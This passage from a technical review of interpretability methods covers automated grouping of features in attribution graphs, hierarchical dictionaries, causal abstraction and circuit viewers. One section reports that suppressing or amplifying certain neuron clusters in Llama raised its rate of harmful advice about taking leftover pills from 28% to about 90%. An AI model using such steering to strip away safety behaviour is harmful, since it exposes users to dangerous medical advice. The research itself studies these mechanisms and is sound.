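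The pipeline condenses these responses into a Cross-Prompt Activation Signature for each feature. The signature records how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, how concentrated its activity is, and whether the peaks fall on content words or on function words such as "is" and "the". Fixed rules then assign one of four roles. The pipeline tries them in this order and stops at the first match:

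- Semantic-Dictionary features peak on one content word only, in at least 80% of the probes. One of them detects "iPhone".
- Say-X features respond much more strongly to function words than to content words, and belong to layer 7 or later of the model's 26 layers.
- Relationship features are active across most of the prompt, with no clear peak.
- Semantic-Concept features peak on several related content words, such as "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of a Hopper painting.

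By default, the pipeline classifies features in the first four layers as Semantic-Dictionary if they match none of the first three rules. It sets aside any features that remain unclassified. It names a semantic feature after the word that activates it most, and a Say-X feature after the nearest suitable content word within seven tokens. It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the pipeline placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)".

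A researcher who disagrees with a group can look up which threshold put a feature there and change it, which is harder to do with a language model's judgement. Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by trial and error on a few pilot circuits. Moving each of the main ones by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of features, so the results aren't sensitive to small changes in the thresholds. But when they applied standard clustering methods to the signatures, they found between 8 and 13 types of feature instead of four. The rules also depend on a list of English function words, and the pipeline failed on a French prompt until they added a French list.

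### Testing groups by swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo tested their supernodes on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by trying to make it answer a different question from the one in the prompt. For a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified those the pipeline had labelled for Minnesota and its capital. The model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St Paul". Attention patterns could change during these tests, so the graph did not force the result in the way it can when they are fixed.

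Changing hundreds of features at once could alter the answer regardless of their labels, so the researchers used two controls. The first was a random set with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant supernodes. For the second, they took the most influential features in each graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. The paper reports 44,596 interventions, while the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596, and neither explains the difference.

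The table shows how often the new answer appeared in the model's next ten tokens.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups, default settings | Labelled groups, best attempt | Random features, best attempt | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
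| First name of a painter | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The "best attempt" figures favour the labelled groups because they had more chances to succeed than the controls. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups at several strengths and counted a success if any of them worked. The random control had three sets of features per pair, and the high-influence control had one. The results at the default settings better indicate how well a researcher would do on a single attempt. The figures for random features are also inconsistent. The paper gives a success rate of 4.6% for random sets on US capitals at the default strength, but a lower rate for the best of three sets, which should be at least as high as the average. Even 4.6% is far below the labelled groups' 31.4%, so the labels clearly carry some information about what the features do.

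The painter results are weak. The high-influence control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and on those pairs the labelled groups did not do significantly better than the control. The scoring was also generous, since any substantial word from the right answer counted as a hit. Birardi and Paulo describe one success, a swap from Seurat to Monet, as a hit "in name only".

Changing more of the correctly labelled groups did not always help. For US capitals, changing only the state and capital features worked on 43.6% of pairs, and also changing the city features reduced this to 31.5%. For books, also changing the character features cut the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city and character features represent the model's input rather than the output it should produce. Supernodes with equally accurate labels can therefore play very different parts in producing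 the answer.

The controls also show that an intervention can easily remove the original answer. On US capitals, intervening on random features removed it in 83% of cases, compared with 93% for labelled features. On the other three kinds of question, random features removed it more often than labelled ones did. This weakens any test that suppresses a supernode and reports only that the answer disappeared, including some tests of hand-made groups. An intervention is much less likely to produce a particular new answer by accident, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

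Someone had already published hand-made supernodes for the Dallas prompt, so Birardi and Paulo could compare their automated groups with human ones. For each of the other 49 states, they tried to change the answer to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automated groups and 38 with the human ones. When they shuffled the human labels among the features, it worked for none.

The automatic groups were much larger than the human ones, changing about 97 features per attempt on average, compared with four. The automatic grouping scored higher on completeness (0.83, compared with 0.70) and replacement (0.53, compared with 0.30), but it used 458 features, while the human annotator used about 21. A reader who wants to check the groups has to go through about 57 features in each of the automatic diagram's eight boxes, compared with four in each of the human diagram's five, even though the two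 diagrams look equally simple.

### Comparing causes and effects

Arora and colleagues built ADAG to group features by what they do in the circuit. They argue that the usual evidence, the texts that most activate a feature and the tokens it directly promotes, is too focused on the place where the feature is active. They traced what activated a random sample of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight tokens before the active one explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, neurons depended increasingly on words further back.

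ADAG therefore computes an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt, which has two parts. If $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$ and $y_j$ the logit of a candidate next token $j$, they are

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

The input attribution measures how much each token contributes to activating the neuron, and the output contribution measures how much the neuron contributes to each logit. The gradient calculation holds attention patterns and other nonlinear parts constant, as in the researchers' earlier work on neuron circuits.

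To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions, $a$, and of their output contributions, $c$. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

It then averages $S$ over all the prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so $a$ is 0.9, but promote mostly different things, so $c$ is 0.1. An ordinary average would give 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $c$ and $S$ are both zero. This helps keep neurons with opposite effects apart, which people also try to do when they group features by hand.

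The last step is spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and looks for sets of neurons with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others, ADAG computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\, S\, D^{-1/2}$$

and finds the eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. These give every neuron $k$ coordinates, and neurons with strong links end up close together. The k-means algorithm then divides them into $k$ clusters by repeatedly assigning each neuron to the nearest cluster centre and moving the centres. Dividing by the total similarities discourages the method from splitting off tiny clusters and leaving one enormous one.

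Arora and colleagues compared this with other ways of clustering neurons from questions about state capitals:

| Method | Variation in cluster size (16 clusters) | Silhouette score (16 clusters) | Opposing pairs (16 clusters) | Opposing pairs (64 clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| ADAG without the division | 1.91 | 0.09 | 1.3% | 11.7% |
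| k-means on the raw profiles | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4% | 10.3% |

ADAG keeps clusters similar in size and almost eliminates opposing pairs (two neurons in the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate token). But its silhouette score is only 0.07. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close each neuron is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. Many neurons would therefore fit almost as well in another cluster, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary.

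People also still choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 64 for the capitals and 20 for a set of medical prompts. A different number would produce a different diagram of the same circuit, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

### Scoring labels by prediction

After clustering, ADAG uses one language model to write descriptions of each cluster and another to predict the cluster's attributions from the description alone. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question, and had an expert describe the same groups. For input attributions, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the language model. For output contributions, the language model's average was higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the expert.

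The comparison favoured the language model, because the researchers picked the best of its 20 descriptions using the same score that they used for the comparison. The expert was also writing for a language model to read, so the result does not show which description would help a person more.

ADAG then ran on the whole capitals dataset without human labels. On the Dallas question, Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7%. Switching off one labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. Both results fit the labels. Switching off most of the other clusters, including several named after other states, had little effect on the top answer.

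A more practical test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without intervention, 28% of responses contained harmful advice. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a cluster triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. ADAG had therefore found groups of neurons that strongly affect a safety-relevant behaviour.

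Other labels in the same experiment suggested the opposite of what the clusters did. Switching off a cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 0%, although the label implied that the rate would rise. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate to 56%, although the label implied that it would fall. One possible reason is that ADAG traces the circuit only from just before the response begins, while the harmful advice may come several words later. A label can therefore be accurate about a cluster's effect on the first word but misleading about its effect on the whole answer.

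### Asking a language model to sort descriptions

Patel and colleagues chose the simplest approach they could think of. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
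2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50 to those groups, leaves them out, or occasionally starts a new group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant to the prompt.

Annotating a graph of about 585 features costs 60 cents, compared with about five cents for a small one. The annotation does not use the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position.

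Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. They used two tests, both with a language model as the judge. In feature detection, the judge reads a group's description and has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of the group. In text detection, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

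| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The comparison with the top 50 features is the fairest, because the groups are about the same size as the human ones. The pipeline did better than people only on feature detection, which tests groups with the same kind of description that the pipeline used to make them. The two were equal on text detection, which uses the original texts. People may have grouped features by their connections in the graph, which feature detection does not measure. Two other judges, from Google and Anthropic, gave a similar ordering on feature detection, so GPT-5 mini favouring its own work does not explain the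 result.

Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. The researchers checked the other three questions by hand and found that the pipeline had missed the relevant features in two, and that the graph for the third had none.

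This is a good result on a favourable task. The instructions to the language model use American states as examples and tell it to keep groups that look like intermediate reasoning steps. It also receives the prompt and the likely answers, which show what a sensible explanation would contain. It must take group names from the feature descriptions, and the intervention results suggest that the groups are real. But a rule that drops groups with no clear connection to the expected reasoning could also remove evidence that the model being studied reached its answer in an unexpected way.

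### Coherent groups that explain little

Automated grouping can score well without producing a good explanation, as happened with arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems, for which a useful diagram would show the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. They had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names described anything that could be called a mechanism. Most were labels for individual symbols, such as "plus sign", or general labels for outputting a number.

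These groups nevertheless scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. The judge could match a label such as "plus sign" to its members because the label was accurate, even though it didn't help explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues likewise conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

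ADAG's correlation scores have a similar limit. They test whether a description predicts a cluster's attributions, but a cluster can have predictable attributions without being a separate step in the computation. The swap tests in probe prompting come closest to testing the mechanism, because they check whether a labelled group can produce a specific new answer. They still don't show that the model normally relies on the whole group, since a supernode with a few important features and dozens of unimportant ones could pass.

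None of the three papers tested whether its diagrams help people understand a circuit. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the effects of interventions from a diagram. They could then give language models the same test to see whether the models are a reasonable substitute for human judges.

### Searching many graphs for interesting ones

Cheap annotation lets researchers look for mechanisms that nobody has thought to study. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which would have cost about $50 at five cents each. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then used the group names to rate the graphs on five qualities, such as hidden intermediate concepts and competing candidate answers. The team used the ratings to choose ten graphs, read these themselves and found two interesting.

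One was for a passage that ended "the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the passage did not mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. The features might also reflect a simpler association, since roads often run beside rivers and many American rivers have a "North Fork". The researchers report no intervention that would distinguish these explanations.

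In the other graph, the model had to name a category of Academy Award. Animation, documentaries and other categories had separate groups, which suggests that the model processed several possible answers in parallel.

The search cut human reading by a factor of 100, but nobody knows what it missed because the researchers did not read a sample of the 990 rejected graphs. The rating criteria came from mechanisms researchers had already described, so the search is best at finding more examples of those. It also depends on the quality of the labels. If the pipeline had labelled an unusual method of addition as "plus sign" and "say a number", nothing in the labels would have led the judge to select it.

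### Whether people still need to read circuits

If language models can read graphs, it may matter less that people struggle to. An AI reader could work from a larger graph with a higher completeness score and report only its conclusion. Arora and colleagues argue that language models will be essential even if researchers completely reverse-engineer a model, because someone would still have to translate the formal result into ordinary language. They also mention the more radical alternative of training language models to turn another model's internal activity directly into text, without drawing a circuit.

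Current AI readers make little use of this freedom. The pipeline that Patel and colleagues built reads features in batches of 50 and ignores how they are connected, so it discards information a human reader would use.

The main objection to automating this work is that people still have to decide whether to believe the conclusion. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a reasonable label, and only an experiment showed that the cluster did something else. A second language model may miss such a mistake if it rates the same explanations as plausible. The problem is more serious when researchers want to know whether an AI system is trustworthy, because an AI used to interpret its circuits would also need checking.

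Checking a summary's conclusion takes less effort than reading the whole graph. For example, swapping Texas features for California ones can confirm that a model used Texas on the Dallas prompt. But this test checks only what the summary includes. A summary that left out the shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" would also pass, and a person who had never seen the graph would not know anything was missing. People therefore need at least some access to the evidence behind a summary, including the parts the AI reader considered unimportant.

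Other researchers question whether detailed circuits should be the goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, explained in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models as fully as possible. The team recommends starting from a concrete problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a task that stands in for it, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. On this view, a readable circuit is worth the effort only if it helps with the problem more than an easier method would.

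The pills experiment shows what such a comparison could look like. ADAG identified the word "ridiculous" as one of the triggers for harmful advice. The researchers who discovered the prompt had already tried more than 150 rewordings of it, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. Rewording a prompt requires no access to the model's internals. Arora and colleagues do not report whether their clusters revealed anything that careful study of the rewordings would have missed.

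The pragmatic approach works best when researchers know what they are looking for. A task can measure how well a method detects harmful medical advice, but it is hard to design one for a mechanism nobody has imagined. Researchers can look for such mechanisms with open-ended searches like the one on Wikipedia text, though the two graphs it produced are a modest start.

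## Choosing and testing a level of description

An accurate label can describe a model at an unhelpful level of detail. In the groups that Patel and colleagues generated automatically for addition, labels for single symbols were too detailed to explain how a model adds, and labels for producing some number were too vague. A researcher needs a level in between, and then has to check that the model works that way.

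### Features that are too specific

Because of feature splitting, dictionaries often contain features narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some, and features became narrower as the CLT grew. Each may still stand for something sensible, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". Smaller dictionaries have broader features but capture less of the model's computation.

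Splitting can lead to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Text about New York could activate both, but if the New York feature also includes the city feature's contribution, it can reconstruct the activation equally well alone, with a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore tends to turn the city feature off for text about New York, so that it represents only the other US cities.

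A graph for a New York prompt would then have no general city node, even if the model processes New York the same way as any other city. Someone who compared it with a graph for Boston might mistake one shared mechanism for two separate ones.

It can be hard to tell whether narrow features come from the dictionary or the model. In their joint replication of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues found that when models produce a rhyme for "bent", they seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for the rhyme itself. The model might combine several rough rules, or the transcoder might have split one good rule into pieces.

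### Dictionaries with several levels

Merging features into supernodes by hand addresses feature splitting, but researchers must repeat the work for each graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that a lasting solution needs a hierarchical dictionary, in which general and specific features exist side by side. They mention two proposals, Matryoshka autoencoders and meta-autoencoders.

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest might consist of the first 1,000 features, the next of the first 10,000, and so on. Training requires each of them to reconstruct the input without help from the features outside it:

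$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert^2 + L_{sparsity}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. If the smallest dictionary has a feature for US cities but none for New York, the city feature has to stay active on text about New York, because no other feature in that dictionary can represent a US city. This reduces the incentive for absorption.

A meta-autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes the decoder vectors of another, already trained sparse autoencoder as input and breaks them into more general parts. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues used one to break a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Features that share a part could be candidates for the same supernode.

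There is some evidence that the levels are useful. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had less absorption than ordinary ones and made it easier to remove a chosen concept from a model, though they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a benchmark of autoencoders the same year, and found that the Matryoshka autoencoders' advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. Both studies tested features, not circuit graphs. A hierarchy could make a graph larger, since a New York prompt would activate the city feature as well as the New York one.

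### Three accounts of one sum

The prompt "calc: 36+59=" illustrates how much the choice of level matters, because researchers have described addition in three ways.

The most detailed account uses lookup-table features. One of these is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show that some step like this is unavoidable. At the equals sign, a feature's input is the sum of a part that depends on the first number, $a$, a part that depends on the second, $b$, and a constant:

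$$g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. But 1 + 3 is 4 and 2 + 4 is 6, so the feature cannot be a detector for "the sum is 5". A model can build such a detector only in a later step, by combining features for particular pairs of inputs. The same limit applies to ordinary neurons, so lookup features are not simply an artefact of the CLT.

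A broader account describes parallel paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size. A feature for sums near 92 and a feature for sums ending in 5 together point to 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the inputs' approximate sizes, the size paths weakened but the last-digit path did not.

The third account is the helix, for which Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark presented evidence in 2025. The representation of a number $n$ combines its size with its position on several circles:

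$$n, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. This one rule covers all 100 pairs of last digits, while a lookup table needs an entry for each pair.

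The accounts are largely compatible. A feature for "ends in 6" marks one position on the circle with $T = 10$, and the size features are a coarse version of the helix's length. Ameisen and colleagues report that keeping only the helix-related part of the activations preserved much of the model's performance at addition. However, some important features in their graphs, such as those for sums starting with 9, don't fit a description in terms of circles. The helix is the most compact account, but it is probably incomplete.

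### Shattered geometry

The helix is missing from attribution graphs of addition because transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not geometry.

For example, a dictionary could replace the circle of last digits with ten features, one for each digit. The active feature would always identify the digit correctly, but ten separate features would not show that 9 is next to 0 or that adding a number means rotating around the circle.

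This type of loss does not lower a graph's completeness score, since all ten features count as explained. Grouping the digits into a supernode cannot recover what was lost, because it hides the differences between them without showing how they are arranged. Lindsey and colleagues suggest training new kinds of replacement model that capture structured spaces directly.

### One run or a general algorithm

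Researchers would also struggle to find the helix from a single prompt, whatever units they used, because 36 + 59 involves only a few points on it. An attribution graph records only the steps the model took on one input, and several different algorithms could produce the same steps.

The interpretability company Goodfire encountered this limit when it studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Other features promoted large numbers regardless of the input, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. The graph for 1711 cannot show which features would take over for 1780. Goodfire's researchers suggest that a family of graphs for many years could give a more general view.

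Lindsey and colleagues list the automatic merging of such graphs as future work, but there are partial substitutes. ADAG, for instance, averages the similarity of neurons over many prompts before it clusters them. Ameisen and colleagues average connections instead. They start with the virtual weight between two features through the residual stream, which is the same on every prompt. With millions of features, many virtual weights are large even though the two features are never active together. They therefore adjust the weight from source $s$ to target $t$ using the features' activations over many texts:

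$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation over the places where the target is active, weighted toward those where the target is most active. It is zero if the two are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest unadjusted weights came from apparently unrelated features, and the largest adjusted weights made much more sense.

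This method can miss inhibitory connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however important the connection is. The method also leaves out connections through attention.

Another option is to study a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. Features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. The resulting description is closer to an algorithm for addition than the graph of 36 + 59 is, although it still has the form of a table.

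### What makes a simplification faithful

Causal abstraction precisely tests whether a simpler account matches a model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability and uses it to describe circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in the same terms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

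The definition uses two causal models, each with variables and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. The variables are the network's activations in the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ and the steps of the proposed algorithm in the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by setting the variable to a fixed value.

A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover,

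$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. This must match the result on the right side, where we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives two pairs of inputs and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. For the first pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero when the inputs are the same, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The two neurons therefore represent the variable "same" together, but neither does alone. Grouping them discards which input was larger, which is safe because the later layers use only the sum of the two neurons.

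Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Researchers trained a network on a version of the task but could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm. They did find matching variables after rotating a layer's activation space so that each new coordinate combined the activations of many neurons.

### Testing a "Texas" supernode

The main chain in the Dallas diagram implies a two-step algorithm with the state as its intermediate variable. Activity in the "Texas" supernode corresponds to one value of this variable, and activity in the "California" supernode to another.

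The natural test is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have on a different input. A researcher would record the activity of all the state features on the Oakland prompt, then run the Dallas prompt with those values substituted. In the algorithm, this sets the state to California and leaves the city as Dallas, so the predicted answer is "Sacramento". If the model still answered "Austin", the two-step algorithm would have failed the test, either because these features do not carry the state or because the shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" outweighs them.

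The algorithm makes further predictions that could refute the grouping:

- If the prompt asks for the largest city in the state, the same swap should produce "Los Angeles". If it changes only answers about capitals, the group represents something narrower than the state.
- If the new values come from a prompt about Houston, the answer should remain "Austin", because the state is the same. If it changes, the group's members carry information that the label omits.
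- If the question is about Dallas itself and the state is irrelevant, swapping the state should not affect the answer.

The experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" resembles this test but is less strict. They chose how strongly to change the features instead of copying the values from the Oakland prompt. Similar swaps needed stronger activation when the new place was not a US state. The result shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that their normal activity does so. But they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they did not fit the groups to the results.

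Suppression tests are less demanding because suppressing the Texas features does not correspond to any state, so the algorithm predicts only that the model will become less likely to say "Austin". Many other groupings lead to the same prediction, and Birardi and Paulo found that random features can also remove the original answer. Suppression is more useful when it leads to a specific prediction, as when suppressing the 6 in 36 + 59 gave an answer ending in 8.

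An abstraction requires agreement for every intervention the maps cover, so one successful swap is not enough to establish it. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, known as interchange intervention accuracy. The success rate of Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US states approximates this measure. With their default settings, the swaps succeeded on less than a third of the pairs, so the two-step algorithm with those groups was far from an exact abstraction. Adding the shortcut to the algorithm might improve the match, but it would make the diagram more complicated.

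### Whether any algorithm can be made to fit

The definition does not limit how complicated the map $\tau$ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that this makes it trivial. They consider maps that first transform each layer's activations in a reversible way and then assign the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables. The interventions use only values that can arise from real inputs. Their proof has five premises:

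1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some set of activations in that layer would produce that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

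They prove from these premises that any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any such network. The second and third premises suggest why. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After an intervention, the map can select activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

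Sutter and colleagues support the theorem with experiments on indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks whether the two names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks one of the names. With a flexible map made from a reversible neural network, the algorithm matched even randomly initialised models with 100% accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so the match is no evidence of how a trained model does the task.

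Flexible maps can also erase useful distinctions. In a small network trained to compare pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in early layers and less well in the third, which suggested where the network stored the relevant variables. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third premises do not hold for every network. Even when a map exists, it may be hard to find. None of their maps got above about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first input and then computed the answer. They attribute this to the limited size of the reversible network.

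The theorem does not apply to linear maps, such as rotations, so one response is to allow only those. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of its linear map rose roughly in step. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. But Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear maps makes an assumption about how networks store information. In their experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task.

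Geiger and colleagues instead accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because any map that satisfies the definition gives real control over the network. But they deny that every true claim of this type is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging whether the two items are the same, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. A contrived map fitted to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this.

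The experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. The algorithm depends only on the order of the names, so a map that had found a real variable should have worked with any names. The same kind of map had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on the test, which should vary something irrelevant to the algorithm.

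Hand-made supernodes are much less flexible than a reversible neural network, because the features are fixed and an analyst only chooses which to group. But the analyst can still choose among hundreds of features, as well as the layers and strengths of the interventions. Making these choices on one set of prompts and testing the swaps on another would guard against fitting the groups to the results. Feature splitting complicates this test, because the Texas features active on a Dallas prompt may be inactive on a Houston prompt. A swap could then fail because the group is missing some of the dictionary's Texas features, even if the model does use the state as an intermediate step.

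## Interactive viewers for circuit graphs

An interactive viewer mainly changes how much of a circuit graph is on the screen at once, whereas pruning and grouping change the graph itself. The viewer keeps the nodes and edges left after pruning and shows a node's details when the reader selects it. In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up this approach to large data sets as an overview first, then zooming and filtering, then details on demand.

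Ameisen and colleagues designed their viewer so that researchers could trace key paths, return to nodes they had explored earlier, and see the information for interpreting a feature only when they needed it. This can reduce the cognitive load that comes from how a graph is presented, without deleting anything from the graph. However, a reader may never open a node that would have changed their conclusion.

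### A session on the Dallas graph

Hanna and colleagues used their library, circuit-tracer, to trace the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, with a CLT of 2.5 million features. The library opens the graph in a browser window with four panes:

- The first pane shows the whole pruned graph and has a control for filtering it further.
- The second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those that it most affects.
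- The third describes the selected feature, with the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
- The fourth holds a smaller graph that the reader builds from chosen nodes.

A reader starts by clicking the output node for "Austin", and the second pane lists the node's strongest inputs. Clicking one of them shows that node's inputs, so the reader can work backwards to the prompt without following lines across a crowded drawing.

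If the selected node is a feature, the reader looks at its example texts and types a label, such as "Texas" for a feature that is active mostly on text about Texas. Clicking a node while holding Ctrl or Command pins it, which copies it to the fourth pane. Clicking several nodes while holding G merges them into a supernode. The page's URL stores the pinned nodes, groups and labels, so a colleague can open the same circuit and a program can extract the nodes to intervene on them.

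The URL that Hanna and colleagues published for this graph lists 26 pinned nodes, which are the output, three words of the prompt and 22 features. Nineteen of the features belong to five supernodes, including "Texas", "state" and "capital", so the fourth pane has 12 items.

The last step is to test the circuit. Hanna and colleagues repeated the earlier test on Haiku, swapping the Texas features for California ones from the Oakland prompt. They multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. They applied the change in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Their chart of the results gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so the probabilities may come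 from a slightly different prompt than the graph.

### Anthropic's viewer, circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

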